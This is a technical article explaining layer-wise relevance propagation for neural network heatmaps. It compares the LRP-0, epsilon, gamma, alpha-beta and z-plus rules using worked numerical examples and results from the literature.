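# Layer-wise relevance propagation: the propagation rules, and which rule to use in which layer

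## Passing relevance backward through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. For example, given a photograph and the network's score for the class "castle", LRP divides that score among the photograph's pixels. A pixel's share is positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it. A heatmap shows these shares, usually with red for positive and blue for negative. Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed LRP for image classifiers in 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Researchers have since used it on text, brain recordings and many other kinds of data.

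Relevance propagation is mainly used to check whether a model gets its right answers for the right reasons. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes two classifiers that recognized horses about equally well, so their accuracy did not reveal that they relied on different parts of the images. For the neural network, the relevance followed the outline of the horse. For the other classifier, an older type called a Fisher vector model, it lay mostly on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures.

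Whether a heatmap can be trusted in that way depends on how each layer splits the relevance it gets from the layer above, which it can do in many ways.

### The network and the score

In the networks discussed here, each neuron $k$ takes a weighted sum of the activations $a_j$ in the layer below, adds a constant $b_k$ (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0, z_k).$$

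The function that sets negative values to zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Neuron $j$ contributes $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ to neuron $k$. "Lower" layers lie near the input and "upper" layers near the output.

Layers differ in how their neurons connect to the layer below. In a dense (fully connected) layer, every neuron takes input from the whole layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from a small patch, and the same weights repeat at every position, so the layer detects the same patterns across the image. Pooling layers merge small blocks of neighbouring activations into one number, either their maximum or their average. A classic image classifier stacks convolutional and pooling layers and puts a few dense layers on top. VGG-16, which appears often in the LRP literature, has 138 million weights across 16 convolutional and dense layers.

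The top layer holds one number per class, the logit. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. LRP normally starts from the logit, because the probability of one class also changes when another class's logit changes. In *Tutorial*, a guide to implementing LRP with code, Montavon (2016) feeds VGG-16 a photograph of a castle and gets logits of 11.029 for "castle", 9.522 for "church" and 9.401 for "monastery". The code sets every output except "castle" to zero and sends 11.029 backward. At the input, each pixel's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its three colour values. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that when the network is wrong, one can start from the true class instead of the winning one to see which features supported it.

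### Splitting relevance at one layer

Suppose we know the relevance $R_k$ of every neuron in some layer. A propagation rule splits each $R_k$ among the neurons below. Nearly all the rules have the form

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} q_{j'k}} R_k,$$

where $q_{jk}$ is some measure of how much neuron $j$ did for neuron $k$. The fraction is $j$'s share of one upper neuron's relevance, and the outer sum collects $j$'s shares from all of them. The rules differ in what they take for $q$. The basic rule, LRP-0, takes the contribution itself:

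$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} R_k.$$

A neuron needs both a high activation and a large weight to get much relevance. Samek and colleagues interpret a high activation as meaning that the feature is present in this particular image, and a large weight as meaning that the layer above uses the feature.

For each upper neuron the fractions sum to 1, so the neuron passes down as much relevance as it receives. The total relevance therefore stays the same from one layer to the next, from the logit to the pixels. This property is called conservation, and Bach and colleagues made it the defining constraint of LRP. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) writes a layer's fractions as a matrix, so the method conserves relevance if every column sums to 1.

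A neuron's bias can break this conservation. If the denominator is the full input sum $z_k$, bias included, then the inputs together get $R_k(1 - b_k/z_k)$. For example, a neuron with contributions 2 and 1, a bias of 1 and a relevance of 4 has an input sum of 4. Its inputs get 2 and 1, and the last unit of relevance stays with the bias. If the bias is negative, the inputs get more than $R_k$. One option is to accept the discrepancy, which is why Samek and colleagues call conservation approximate in practice. Another, which Bach and colleagues allow, is to spread the remainder over the inputs. A third is to leave the bias out of the denominator, which makes conservation exact. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write the rule this way in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. However, one of the main results about LRP-0 holds only if the bias stays in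 the denominator.

In code, a layer takes four steps:

1. Forward pass: compute $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$.
2. Division: $s_k = R_k / z_k$.
3. Backward pass: $c_j = \sum_k w_{jk} s_k$.
4. Product: $R_j = a_j c_j$.

LRP needs very little new code because deep learning libraries already have fast routines for the forward and backward passes through dense, convolutional and average-pooling layers. Many other rules follow the same four steps but change the weights or the denominator. For one such rule, Montavon and colleagues estimate that the whole explanation takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass.

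### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, three hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases.

| Hidden neuron | Weights from $x_1$, $x_2$ | Input sum | Activation | Weight to output | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3, −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The output is $4 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1) + 0 \cdot 5 = 3$, so there are 3 units of relevance to divide. The hidden neurons contribute 4, −1 and 0 to the output. These contributions sum to 3, so LRP-0 assigns each neuron relevance equal to its contribution. Neuron C has the largest weight to the output but receives no relevance because it is inactive.

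For the lower layer, step 1 gives the input sums 4, 1 and −1. Dividing the relevances by them gives $s = (1, -1, 0)$. The backward pass then gives $c_1 = 2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot (-1) = -1$ for the first input and $c_2 = 1 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot (-1) = 2$ for the second. Multiplying by the inputs gives $R_1 = -1$ and $R_2 = 4$, which again sum to 3. The first input has negative relevance even though its weights to A and B are both positive, because its weight to B is larger and B counts against the class.

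### LRP-0 is gradient times input

The numbers −1 and 2 from the backward pass are also the gradient of the output, the rate at which it changes as each input changes. If $x_1$ rises by a small amount, A rises by twice that amount and B by three times, so the output falls by as much as $x_1$ rose. More generally, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just A Black Box* that LRP-0, applied in every layer of a network with piecewise linear activations, gives each input feature a relevance equal to its value times its gradient.

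The proof works backward from the output. Let $f$ be the logit and $g_k = \partial f / \partial a_k$ its gradient at neuron $k$. At the output, relevance is $f$, which is the activation times a gradient of 1. Now suppose $R_k = a_k g_k$ holds in some layer. If neuron $k$ is active, then $z_k = a_k$, so the division in step 2 gives $s_k = g_k$. If it is inactive, $R_k$ and $s_k$ are both zero, as is the gradient through an inactive ReLU. Step 3 then computes $\sum_k w_{jk} g_k$ over the active neurons, which by the chain rule is the gradient at neuron $j$. Multiplying by $a_j$ gives $R_j = a_j g_j$, and the argument repeats one layer down.

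The cancellation of $a_k$ against $z_k$ requires both the bias in the denominator and the ReLU. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that for other activation functions the rule still amounts to input times a kind of gradient, but with the slope of the function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For tanh at an input of 2, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio about 0.48, so the rule and input times gradient give different results. The equivalence also holds for max pooling if all the relevance goes to the input that held the maximum.

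*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) observes that one can compute LRP-0 from an ordinary gradient as gradient times input, which involves no division and so avoids denominators near zero.

Gradient times input estimates how much the score would change if a feature went to zero, so uniform LRP-0 has what *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls an implicit zero reference. What zero means depends on how the data is scaled. In Montavon's example with handwritten digits, black is −1 and white is +1, so a mid-grey pixel has the value 0 and never gets any relevance, however the network uses it. Montavon and colleagues also attribute an excess of negative relevance to the distant reference point. When they applied gradient times input to a convolutional network trained on the same kind of digits, 38% of the relevance was negative,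 far more than the proportion of pixels that were really evidence against the class.

The most serious inherited problem is gradient shattering. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that as standard feedforward networks get deeper, their gradients look more like white noise, and the gradients at nearby inputs have little in common. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space. Each region has a different gradient, and the number of regions tends to grow very quickly with depth. A small step in the input can therefore cross many boundaries, and the gradient jumps at each one even though the score hardly changes.

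That analysis covers untrained networks, and skip connections (links that carry activations past a layer unchanged) greatly reduced the effect, so it does not by itself prove that LRP-0 fails on a trained classifier. The evidence from trained classifiers is more informal, but it also suggests that LRP-0 works poorly in deep networks. Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied LRP-0 to every layer of VGG-16 on a picture of a dog and a cat. The resulting map was intricate and speckled, and it barely changed when they switched the class from dog to cat, though they note that the rule works well on shallower networks. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which optimizes LRP heatmaps during training, also describes LRP-0 as noisy for deep networks.

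Gradient times input can also fail in shallow networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network with one convolutional layer and two hidden dense layers to detect DNA sequences that contain both of two short patterns. In the one sequence they show, gradient times input missed one of the patterns entirely. Their own rival method, DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input, found both. They attribute DeepLIFT's advantage to the non-zero biases of real networks, but one sequence is weak evidence. They also object to gradients more generally, because a switched-off ReLU has zero gradient even when the fact that it is off is informative. LRP-0 likewise gives such a neuron zero relevance, at any depth.

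### How researchers score heatmaps

So far "noisy" has been a judgement by eye, which is unreliable when methods disagree as much as these do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers therefore score heatmaps, and the scores fall into five broad families. Localization scores measure how much of the relevance lies inside the object that the class names, which makes sense only if the model really used the object and not its surroundings. Faithfulness scores measure how fast the class score drops as the regions with the highest relevance are removed. A steep drop suggests that the heatmap shows what the model used, though the result depends partly on what replaces the removed regions. Sparseness scores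 measure how few pixels hold most of the relevance, since a concentrated heatmap is easier to read, though it may leave things out. Stability scores measure whether nearly identical inputs get nearly identical heatmaps. Montavon and colleagues tested this by sliding a digit slowly across the frame and tracking the relevance in each quarter of the image. Class-dependence scores measure whether the heatmap changes when one asks about a different class, such as the cat instead of the dog. No single family is enough, since even a heatmap that never changed would score perfectly on stability.

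### One nearly balanced neuron

A single neuron can illustrate the instability of LRP-0. A neuron with no bias and two inputs that contribute +3 and −2.9 has an output of 0.1. If its relevance is 1, LRP-0 divides each contribution by 0.1 and assigns the inputs relevances of +30 and −29.

The shares sum to 1, so conservation holds, but it doesn't limit their size. Bach and colleagues warned in the original paper that the shares can grow without bound as the input sum approaches zero. If every layer above uses LRP-0, the neuron's relevance shrinks along with its output, which prevents this growth. A relevance of 1 at an output of 0.1 then means a gradient of 10. As the negative contribution approaches −3, the shares stay near +30 and −30 until the neuron switches off and both drop to zero, even though its output has changed by only 0.1.

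Montavon and colleagues show this happening in a small but complete network. The network computes the larger of two positive numbers as half the sum of three ReLU neurons, whose input sums are $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$. At the input (1.01, 1), gradient times input assigns all the relevance, 1.01, to the first number and none to the second. At (1, 1.01), it assigns all the relevance to the second number, although the output is the same. This is because at (1.01, 1) the neuron for $x_1 - x_2$ has an output of only 0.01 and a relevance of only 0.005, yet LRP-0 turns that 0.005 into +0.505 for the first input and −0.5 for the second.

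Conservation alone does not determine which rule to use instead. Bach and colleagues describe splitting relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the neuron with contributions of +3 and −2.9, this would give shares of about 0.51 and 0.49, which also sum to 1, but it would count the input that lowered the neuron's activation as support for the prediction. The other LRP rules reduce the shares of +30 and −29 in less crude ways, and practitioners usually combine several of these rules in one network.

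## The epsilon rule and its stabilizer

The simplest repair for a nearly balanced neuron is to keep its denominator away from zero. Bach and colleagues did this in the original LRP paper by adding a constant, epsilon, to the size of the input sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\, s(z_k)} R_k, \qquad s(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

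This is the epsilon rule, and the added term is its stabilizer. The stabilizer has the same sign as the input sum, so it moves the denominator away from zero, to a magnitude of $|z_k| + \epsilon$. The usual sign function is zero at zero, so a sum of exactly zero would still cause division by zero. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), an early application of LRP to Fisher vector models, and *ECQx* (2021), which uses LRP to compress networks, therefore both set $s(0)$ to 1. Setting epsilon to zero gives LRP-0.

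### How much relevance survives

Suppose neuron $k$ has no bias, so that its contributions add up to $z_k$. Together, its inputs then get

$$\sum_j \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\, s(z_k)} R_k = \frac{z_k}{z_k + \epsilon\, s(z_k)} R_k = \frac{|z_k|}{|z_k| + \epsilon} R_k.$$

The remaining fraction of the relevance, $\epsilon / (|z_k| + \epsilon)$, is lost from the explanation. The stabilizer acts like an extra input that contributes epsilon and absorbs a share of the relevance, much as a bias does, so that share never reaches a pixel. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) derives the same loss and notes that exact conservation would require handling the remainder separately.

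The rule can also remove negative relevance, so a total close to the score is weak evidence that the rule removed little. In the small network from the previous section, with the rule applied to the lower layer and an epsilon of 0.25, neuron A has an input sum of 4 and a relevance of 4, and loses 0.24. Neuron B has an input sum of 1 and a relevance of −1, and loses 0.2 of its negative relevance. The two inputs end up with −0.52 and 3.48 instead of −1 and 4, but the total only falls from 3 to 2.96 because the two losses nearly cancel. If B had lost more than A, the total would have risen above the score. *Analyzing Classifiers* lists both absorbed and generated relevance as a drawback of the stabilizer.

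Bach and colleagues left the stabilizer out of their main experiments on handwritten digits. They noted that it makes relevance leak between layers, particularly when the class being explained is not the digit in the image.

### Why epsilon filters out weak and conflicting signals

With an epsilon of 0.25, the denominator of the nearly balanced neuron rises from 0.1 to 0.35. If its relevance is 1, its inputs get +8.57 and −8.29 instead of +30 and −29. These shares sum to 0.29, so the neuron passes on only 29% of its relevance, while a neuron with an output of 10 passes on 98%.

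| Neuron's output | Epsilon 0.000001 | Epsilon 0.25 | Epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.999% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 80% | 9% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 98% | 50% |

Epsilon thus removes most of the relevance of neurons that barely respond to the image and of neurons whose strong contributions nearly cancel. *ECQx* describes this as absorbing relevance from "weak or contradictory contributions".

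The filter is crude because it depends only on the neuron's input sum. It multiplies all of a neuron's shares by the same factor, so it never changes the proportions between them. For example, contributions of +103 and −93 conflict strongly, but they sum to 10, so the neuron keeps 98% of its relevance and still passes down about +10 and −9 for each unit of relevance it receives. A neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 loses 71% of its relevance, even though its contributions don't conflict.

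In a ReLU network, the filter amounts to a softer version of the ReLU's switch. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each neuron by 1 if the neuron is active and by 0 if it is not. Suppose an active neuron has relevance $R_k = a_k g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient or whatever the layers above have made of it. The division step of the epsilon rule then gives

$$s_k = \frac{a_k g_k}{a_k + \epsilon} = g_k \cdot \frac{a_k}{a_k + \epsilon}.$$

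The multiplier now rises gradually from 0 towards 1 as the neuron becomes more active. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* uses a reformulation of this kind, in which the heatmap is the input times a modified gradient, to explain why training a network on epsilon heatmaps had worked better than training it on LRP-0 heatmaps.

The softer switch also reduces the jumps of LRP-0. In the network that computes the larger of two numbers, LRP-0 gave all the relevance to the larger one. With an epsilon of 0.25 in the lower layer, the inputs (1.01, 1) get 0.47 and 0.43, and the inputs (1, 1.01) get 0.43 and 0.47, but 0.12 of the 1.01 units of relevance disappears.

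Very large values of epsilon give sparse maps because the losses multiply from layer to layer. With an epsilon of 0.25, the factors along a path through five layers leave 88% of its relevance if the neurons have outputs of 10, and 33% if they have outputs of 1. With an epsilon of 10, they leave 3% and about 0.0006%, so the strong path keeps some 5,000 times as much. Once a heatmap is rescaled for display, only the strongest paths remain visible. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents an LRP package for R, also notes that a larger epsilon leaves only the most salient relevance.

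### A safety constant or a noise filter

People use epsilon for two different purposes. A tiny epsilon prevents division by zero and does almost nothing else. Zennit, a widely used LRP library for PyTorch, sets epsilon to 0.000001 by default. At that value, the nearly balanced neuron still passes down almost exactly +30 and −29. A heatmap labelled "LRP-epsilon" may therefore be almost identical to an LRP-0 heatmap, including its noise.

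A large epsilon is meant to change the result. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses a value of 0.1 in every layer of a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-variable model. The resulting scores resembled gradient times input but were spread more smoothly. Zennit's documentation likewise describes epsilon as "not always only a stabilizer value".

The two uses overlap. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) reports needing no stabilizer on toy tasks and using 0.001 for most LRP variants on sentiment analysis. One variant was still numerically unstable at 0.001, so the researchers tried seven values between 0.001 and 1 and took the lowest that worked, 0.2. They chose it purely for stability, but a constant that large also removes a good deal of relevance from any neuron with a small input sum.

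The effect of a given epsilon depends on the scale of the layer's input sums. A value of 0.25 is negligible if the sums are typically around 100, but drastic if they are around 0.1. This scale is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the epsilon heatmap because epsilon is now ten times smaller relative to the sums.

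### Stabilizers in software

One solution is to tie the stabilizer to the size of the layer's input sums. The master's thesis *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022, TU Berlin) compares three denominators. The plain version adds epsilon whatever the sign of the sum. Zennit gives epsilon the sign of the sum before adding it. Montavon's tutorial code multiplies epsilon by the root mean square of the layer's sums (the square root of their average square), then adds the result and a constant $10^{-9}$, whatever the sign of the sum.

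The differences show up in a layer with input sums of −0.24, 0.1 and 10, whose root mean square is 5.78. With an epsilon of 0.25, the denominators are:

| Stabilizer | Sum −0.24 | Sum 0.1 | Sum 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned constant | 0.01 | 0.35 | 10.25 |
| Signed constant (Zennit) | −0.49 | 0.35 | 10.25 |
| Scaled, unsigned (tutorial) | 1.20 | 1.54 | 11.44 |

With scaling, the neuron with a sum of 0.1 keeps 6% of its relevance instead of 29%, because its neighbour is so much larger. Rescaling the weights as described above doesn't change the scaled version's heatmap, apart from the effect of the tiny added constant. Zennit accepts a custom function in place of the fixed number, so its users can write a stabilizer that is both scaled and signed.

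The unsigned constant is dangerous for small negative sums. When the sum is −0.24, the constant shrinks the denominator to 0.01, and the neuron's inputs together receive −24 times its relevance. When the sum is exactly −0.25, the code divides by zero. The scaled version avoids such extreme values in this example, but it makes the denominator positive, which reverses the sign of every share.

In a plain ReLU network these errors are often harmless, because a neuron with a negative input sum is inactive and has no relevance to pass on. They matter in layers without a ReLU, such as an output layer with a negative logit. They can also matter if the code leaves the bias out of the denominator, because the remaining sum can then be negative even for an active neuron.

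Bermúdez Schettino found that the plain version failed on VGG-16, where the heatmap for a photograph of a castle had patches of relevance several orders of magnitude too large. The same code gave a normal heatmap for a second castle photograph, but patches appeared there too when he changed the rule settings. The plotting settings also affected how visible the patches were, so a user could overlook them.

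He attributes the patches to violations of conservation but does not trace them to particular neurons. The lack of a sign is unlikely to be the whole explanation. He notes that instability can also occur with Zennit, whose constant is signed, and he produced the patches with combinations of rules and with a uniform gamma rule, not with the epsilon rule alone. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* also warns of numerical inconsistencies in very deep models despite the stabilizer.

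He recommends building automatic checks into the code. He compared the total relevance between layers and also recorded the smallest and largest scores, because shares of +30 and −29 sum to 1 and so pass any test of the total.

### Why the rule suits dense and upper layers

Practitioners rarely use epsilon as a filter throughout a deep network. They tend to use the epsilon rule in the upper layers, where its main advantage is that it keeps negative evidence.

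For example, given a picture of a dog and a cat, three neurons that respond to fur, floppy ears and whiskers might have activations of 4, 2 and 2. If the dog logit is fur plus ears minus whiskers, and the cat logit is fur plus whiskers minus ears, both logits are 4. With an epsilon of 0.25, the epsilon rule assigns the three neurons relevances of 3.76, 1.88 and −1.88 for the dog, and 3.76, −1.88 and 1.88 for the cat. Fur has the same relevance for both classes, while ears and whiskers have opposite signs. A rule that used only positive contributions would assign 2.67, 1.33 and 0 for the dog, and 2.67, 0 and 1.33 for the cat. The difference at the ears neuron would shrink from 3.76 to 1.33, and the relevance passed to the lower layers would be much more similar for the two classes.

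Keeping negative contributions makes the relevance scores less stable as the number of layers grows. If a neuron's positive contributions are twice as large as its negative ones, LRP-0 turns each unit of relevance into +2 and −1, which is 3 units in absolute value. If this happened at every neuron and nothing cancelled, the total would grow 27-fold over the three dense layers of VGG-16 and about 43-million-fold over all 16 layers. In practice, much of it cancels where shares from different neurons meet, but what remains is a small difference between large numbers, and a slight change in the image can reverse its sign. Epsilon does little about this when the input sums are large, so the epsilon rule is a reasonable choice for a few layers near the output but a poor one for the many convolutional layers below.

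The choice between epsilon and LRP-0 hardly matters in the top layer. Only one logit carries relevance there, so the stabilizer multiplies the whole explanation by a single factor. For the castle logit of 11.029 and an epsilon of 0.25, that factor is 0.98. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* treats LRP-0 as the standard choice for this layer. Sources differ on how far down LRP-0 should extend. Zennit's documentation describes LRP-0 as most common in upper layers and epsilon in middle ones. The tutorial's composite, as Bermúdez Schettino lists it, applies epsilon to the upper convolutional layers and LRP-0 to the dense layers above them.

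The size of the constant may matter less than these arguments suggest. Bermúdez Schettino varied epsilon on a single image, the castle photograph, and judged by eye that most of the differences between heatmaps were negligible. The clearest change he saw was on a lamp post at the top of the picture, when epsilon was 1 in every layer.

### Two recent alternatives

If epsilon is much larger than the input sum $z_k$, the share $z_{jk} / (z_k + \epsilon)$ is close to $z_{jk} / \epsilon$. The share then barely depends on $z_k$, so the rule no longer measures what fraction of the neuron's activation an input supplied. DynamicLRP, presented in *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), does without a large epsilon. It applies LRP to the elementary operations of a network, such as additions and matrix products. Its formulas for linear layers and attention include epsilon, which the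 paper describes as a small stabilizer against division by zero.

The gamma rule is an alternative meant to reduce noise by giving more weight to positive contributions. For additions, splitting relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values prevents opposite signs from cancelling in the denominator, but it also treats an input that lowered the sum as if it had raised it.

On VGG-16, Lee and Millan Arias blurred pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves of the class score. DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit 1.69. DynamicLRP's advantage came entirely from the least-relevant-first order, and Zennit did slightly better when the most relevant pixels were blurred first. No experiment varies epsilon alone, so we can't tell from these results how much the stabilizer matters.

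Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, object to tuned constants altogether, because the right values depend on the images and require an expert to find them. Their method, R-LRP, replaces the input sum in the denominator with the number of inputs, $M_k$:

$$R_j \propto \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{M_k} R_k.$$

R-LRP requires no constant and, in an ordinary layer, no division by a small number. Nyiri and Gibaru tested it by keeping only the pixels with the largest relevance, blacking out the rest and checking whether the network still chose the same class. On a classifier of cats and dogs, R-LRP reached an accuracy of 81% with 15% of the input values, compared with 62% for the next best rule. On VGG-16, with two images for each of 1,000 classes, the epsilon rule did worst, at about 2.5% accuracy with a quarter of the pixels. On ResNet50, a deeper network with skip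 connections, the epsilon rule overflowed unless epsilon exceeded 1, and Nyiri and Gibaru considered the resulting maps bad.

The epsilon rule performs poorly here when applied to every layer, but the comparison includes no composite that limits it to the upper layers. The value of epsilon on VGG-16 is also unclear. The experiments on a smaller network used 0.01 and 0.001, which would make the rule nearly identical to LRP-0. The paper's formula has an unsigned constant, which may have contributed to the overflow on ResNet50, where the last layer of each block can have negative sums that carry relevance.

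Nyiri and Gibaru's R-LRP is also closer to the epsilon rule than it looks. It divides by $M_k$ instead of the input sum, and $M_k$ is constant within a dense layer because every neuron there has the same number of inputs. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule approaches the same result as epsilon grows, apart from the overall scale, because a neuron's own sum stops affecting the shares. If the VGG-16 test did use a tiny epsilon, it compared almost no filtering with the strongest possible filtering, and the strongest filtering performed better.

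By the same algebra, without a bias, neuron $k$ passes down $z_k / M_k$ times its relevance. This factor differs from neuron to neuron, which weakens Nyiri and Gibaru's statement that R-LRP conserves relevance up to a factor. At skip connections, they rescale the two branches so that their totals match, which again means dividing by a sum that can be close to zero.

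## Gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus: rules that favour positive contributions

When a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the epsilon rule limits the size of the relevance shares by discarding relevance, but leaves the positive and negative shares almost equal in size. The gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules instead give positive contributions more weight than negative ones, which keeps the shares small and, in most cases, conserves the total relevance.

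### The three formulas

Let a superscript plus keep a number if it is positive and replace it with zero otherwise, and let a superscript minus do the same for negative numbers. The gamma rule adds an extra gamma times each positive weight:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)} R_k.$$

A gamma of 0.25 increases positive weights by 25% and leaves negative weights unchanged. The code follows the same four steps as LRP-0 but uses the altered weights in the forward and backward passes. The default gamma is 0.25 in Zennit, as it is in the Julia LRP library RelevancePropagation.jl, according to that library's *API Reference*.

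The alpha-beta rule is older and comes from the original LRP paper. It divides the positive contributions by their own total, does the same for the negative ones, and combines the results:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \ge 0.$$

Both fractions are positive or zero, and each adds up to 1 over the inputs. The positive contributions therefore get alpha times $R_k$ between them, the negative ones get minus beta times $R_k$, and the total is $R_k$. The usual settings are alpha 2 with beta 1, and alpha 1 with beta 0. The second setting is the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

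$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} R_k.$$

Some papers use a different sign convention. Kohlbrenner and colleagues put a plus sign before beta and require alpha and beta to add up to 1, and Nyiri and Gibaru state the same condition. In that notation, an alpha of 2 goes with a beta of −1. Entering alpha 2 and beta 1 into the formula with the plus sign gives negative contributions positive relevance, and every neuron passes down three times the relevance it received.

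### How the rules connect

When gamma is 0, the gamma rule is LRP-0. As gamma grows, the positive contributions dominate the denominator and the shares of the negative ones shrink towards zero. The rule therefore approaches z-plus, as Samek and colleagues and *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) both note.

For the neuron with contributions of +3 and −2.9, a gamma of 0.25 raises the positive contribution to 3.75, so the denominator is 0.85 instead of 0.1. The shares are then +4.41 and −3.41 instead of +30 and −29. As gamma grows, the shares approach the z-plus values of 1 and 0. They are +1.94 and −0.94 with a gamma of 1, and +1.10 and −0.10 with a gamma of 10.

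Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, arrived at the z-plus rule from a model of human visual attention. In their method, a random walk starts at the output neuron and moves down one layer at a time. From each neuron, it moves to one of the inputs with a probability proportional to the input's activation times its weight, and it never follows a negative weight. These probabilities are the fractions that z-plus uses to distribute relevance. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, point out that the two methods agree because Zhang and colleagues assume that activations are never negative. Unlike other alpha-beta settings, z-plus can also be derived from a Taylor expansion at each neuron.

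*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) shows that LRP-0, alpha-beta and z-plus solve the same type of optimization problem. Each rule is the unique admissible way of sending relevance backward that stays closest, in relative entropy, to a given reference flow. For LRP-0, the reference flow is the signed contributions. This clarifies how the rules are related, but it doesn't determine which one to use, since each is optimal for its own problem.

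### Amplification

In practice, the rules differ mainly in how large the shares can get. Here, a neuron's amplification means the sum of the absolute values of its shares. With LRP-0, the nearly balanced neuron has an amplification of 30 + 29 = 59. The table compares this neuron with one whose contributions, +10 and −1, are far from balanced.

| Rule | Shares for +3, −2.9 | Amplification | Shares for +10, −1 | Amplification |
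|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | +30, −29 | 59 | +1.11, −0.11 | 1.2 |
| Gamma 0.25 | +4.41, −3.41 | 7.8 | +1.09, −0.09 | 1.2 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | +2, −1 | 3 | +2, −1 | 3 |
| Z-plus | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Amplification matters because it also applies to errors and small fluctuations. Suppose a change in the image shifts the relevance of the nearly balanced neuron by 0.01. Even if the shares stay the same, the relevances of its inputs shift by 0.59 in total under LRP-0, but by only 0.01 under z-plus, because an amplification of 1 cannot make the shift grow. Under LRP-0, the next layer down can amplify the shift again. Over many layers the factors multiply, as in the earlier estimate for VGG-16, and small fluctuations can become visible noise.

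For the gamma rule, let $P$ be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and $N$ the size of the sum of its negative ones. Its amplification is then

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)P + N}{(1+\gamma)P - N}.$$

An active neuron without a bias has $P$ greater than $N$, so its amplification is below $(2+\gamma)/\gamma$. That limit is 9 for a gamma of 0.25 and infinite for LRP-0. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) proves that the largest amplification in a layer falls steadily as gamma grows, as does an upper bound for the whole network. The neuron with the largest amplification is the same at every gamma, since the ranking depends only on the ratio of $N$ to $P$.

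For alpha-beta, amplification is alpha plus beta at every neuron with contributions of both signs, so higher values of alpha and beta should give noisier heatmaps. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that sufficiently large values do produce rather noisy maps.

Lower amplification also removes the jump that LRP-0 produced in the small network that computes the larger of two numbers. At the input (1.01, 1), the inputs get relevance of 0.53 and 0.48 with a gamma of 0.25 in the lower layer, and 0.51 and 0.50 with z-plus. Swapping the two numbers moves only a little relevance, and none is lost, whereas the epsilon rule loses some.

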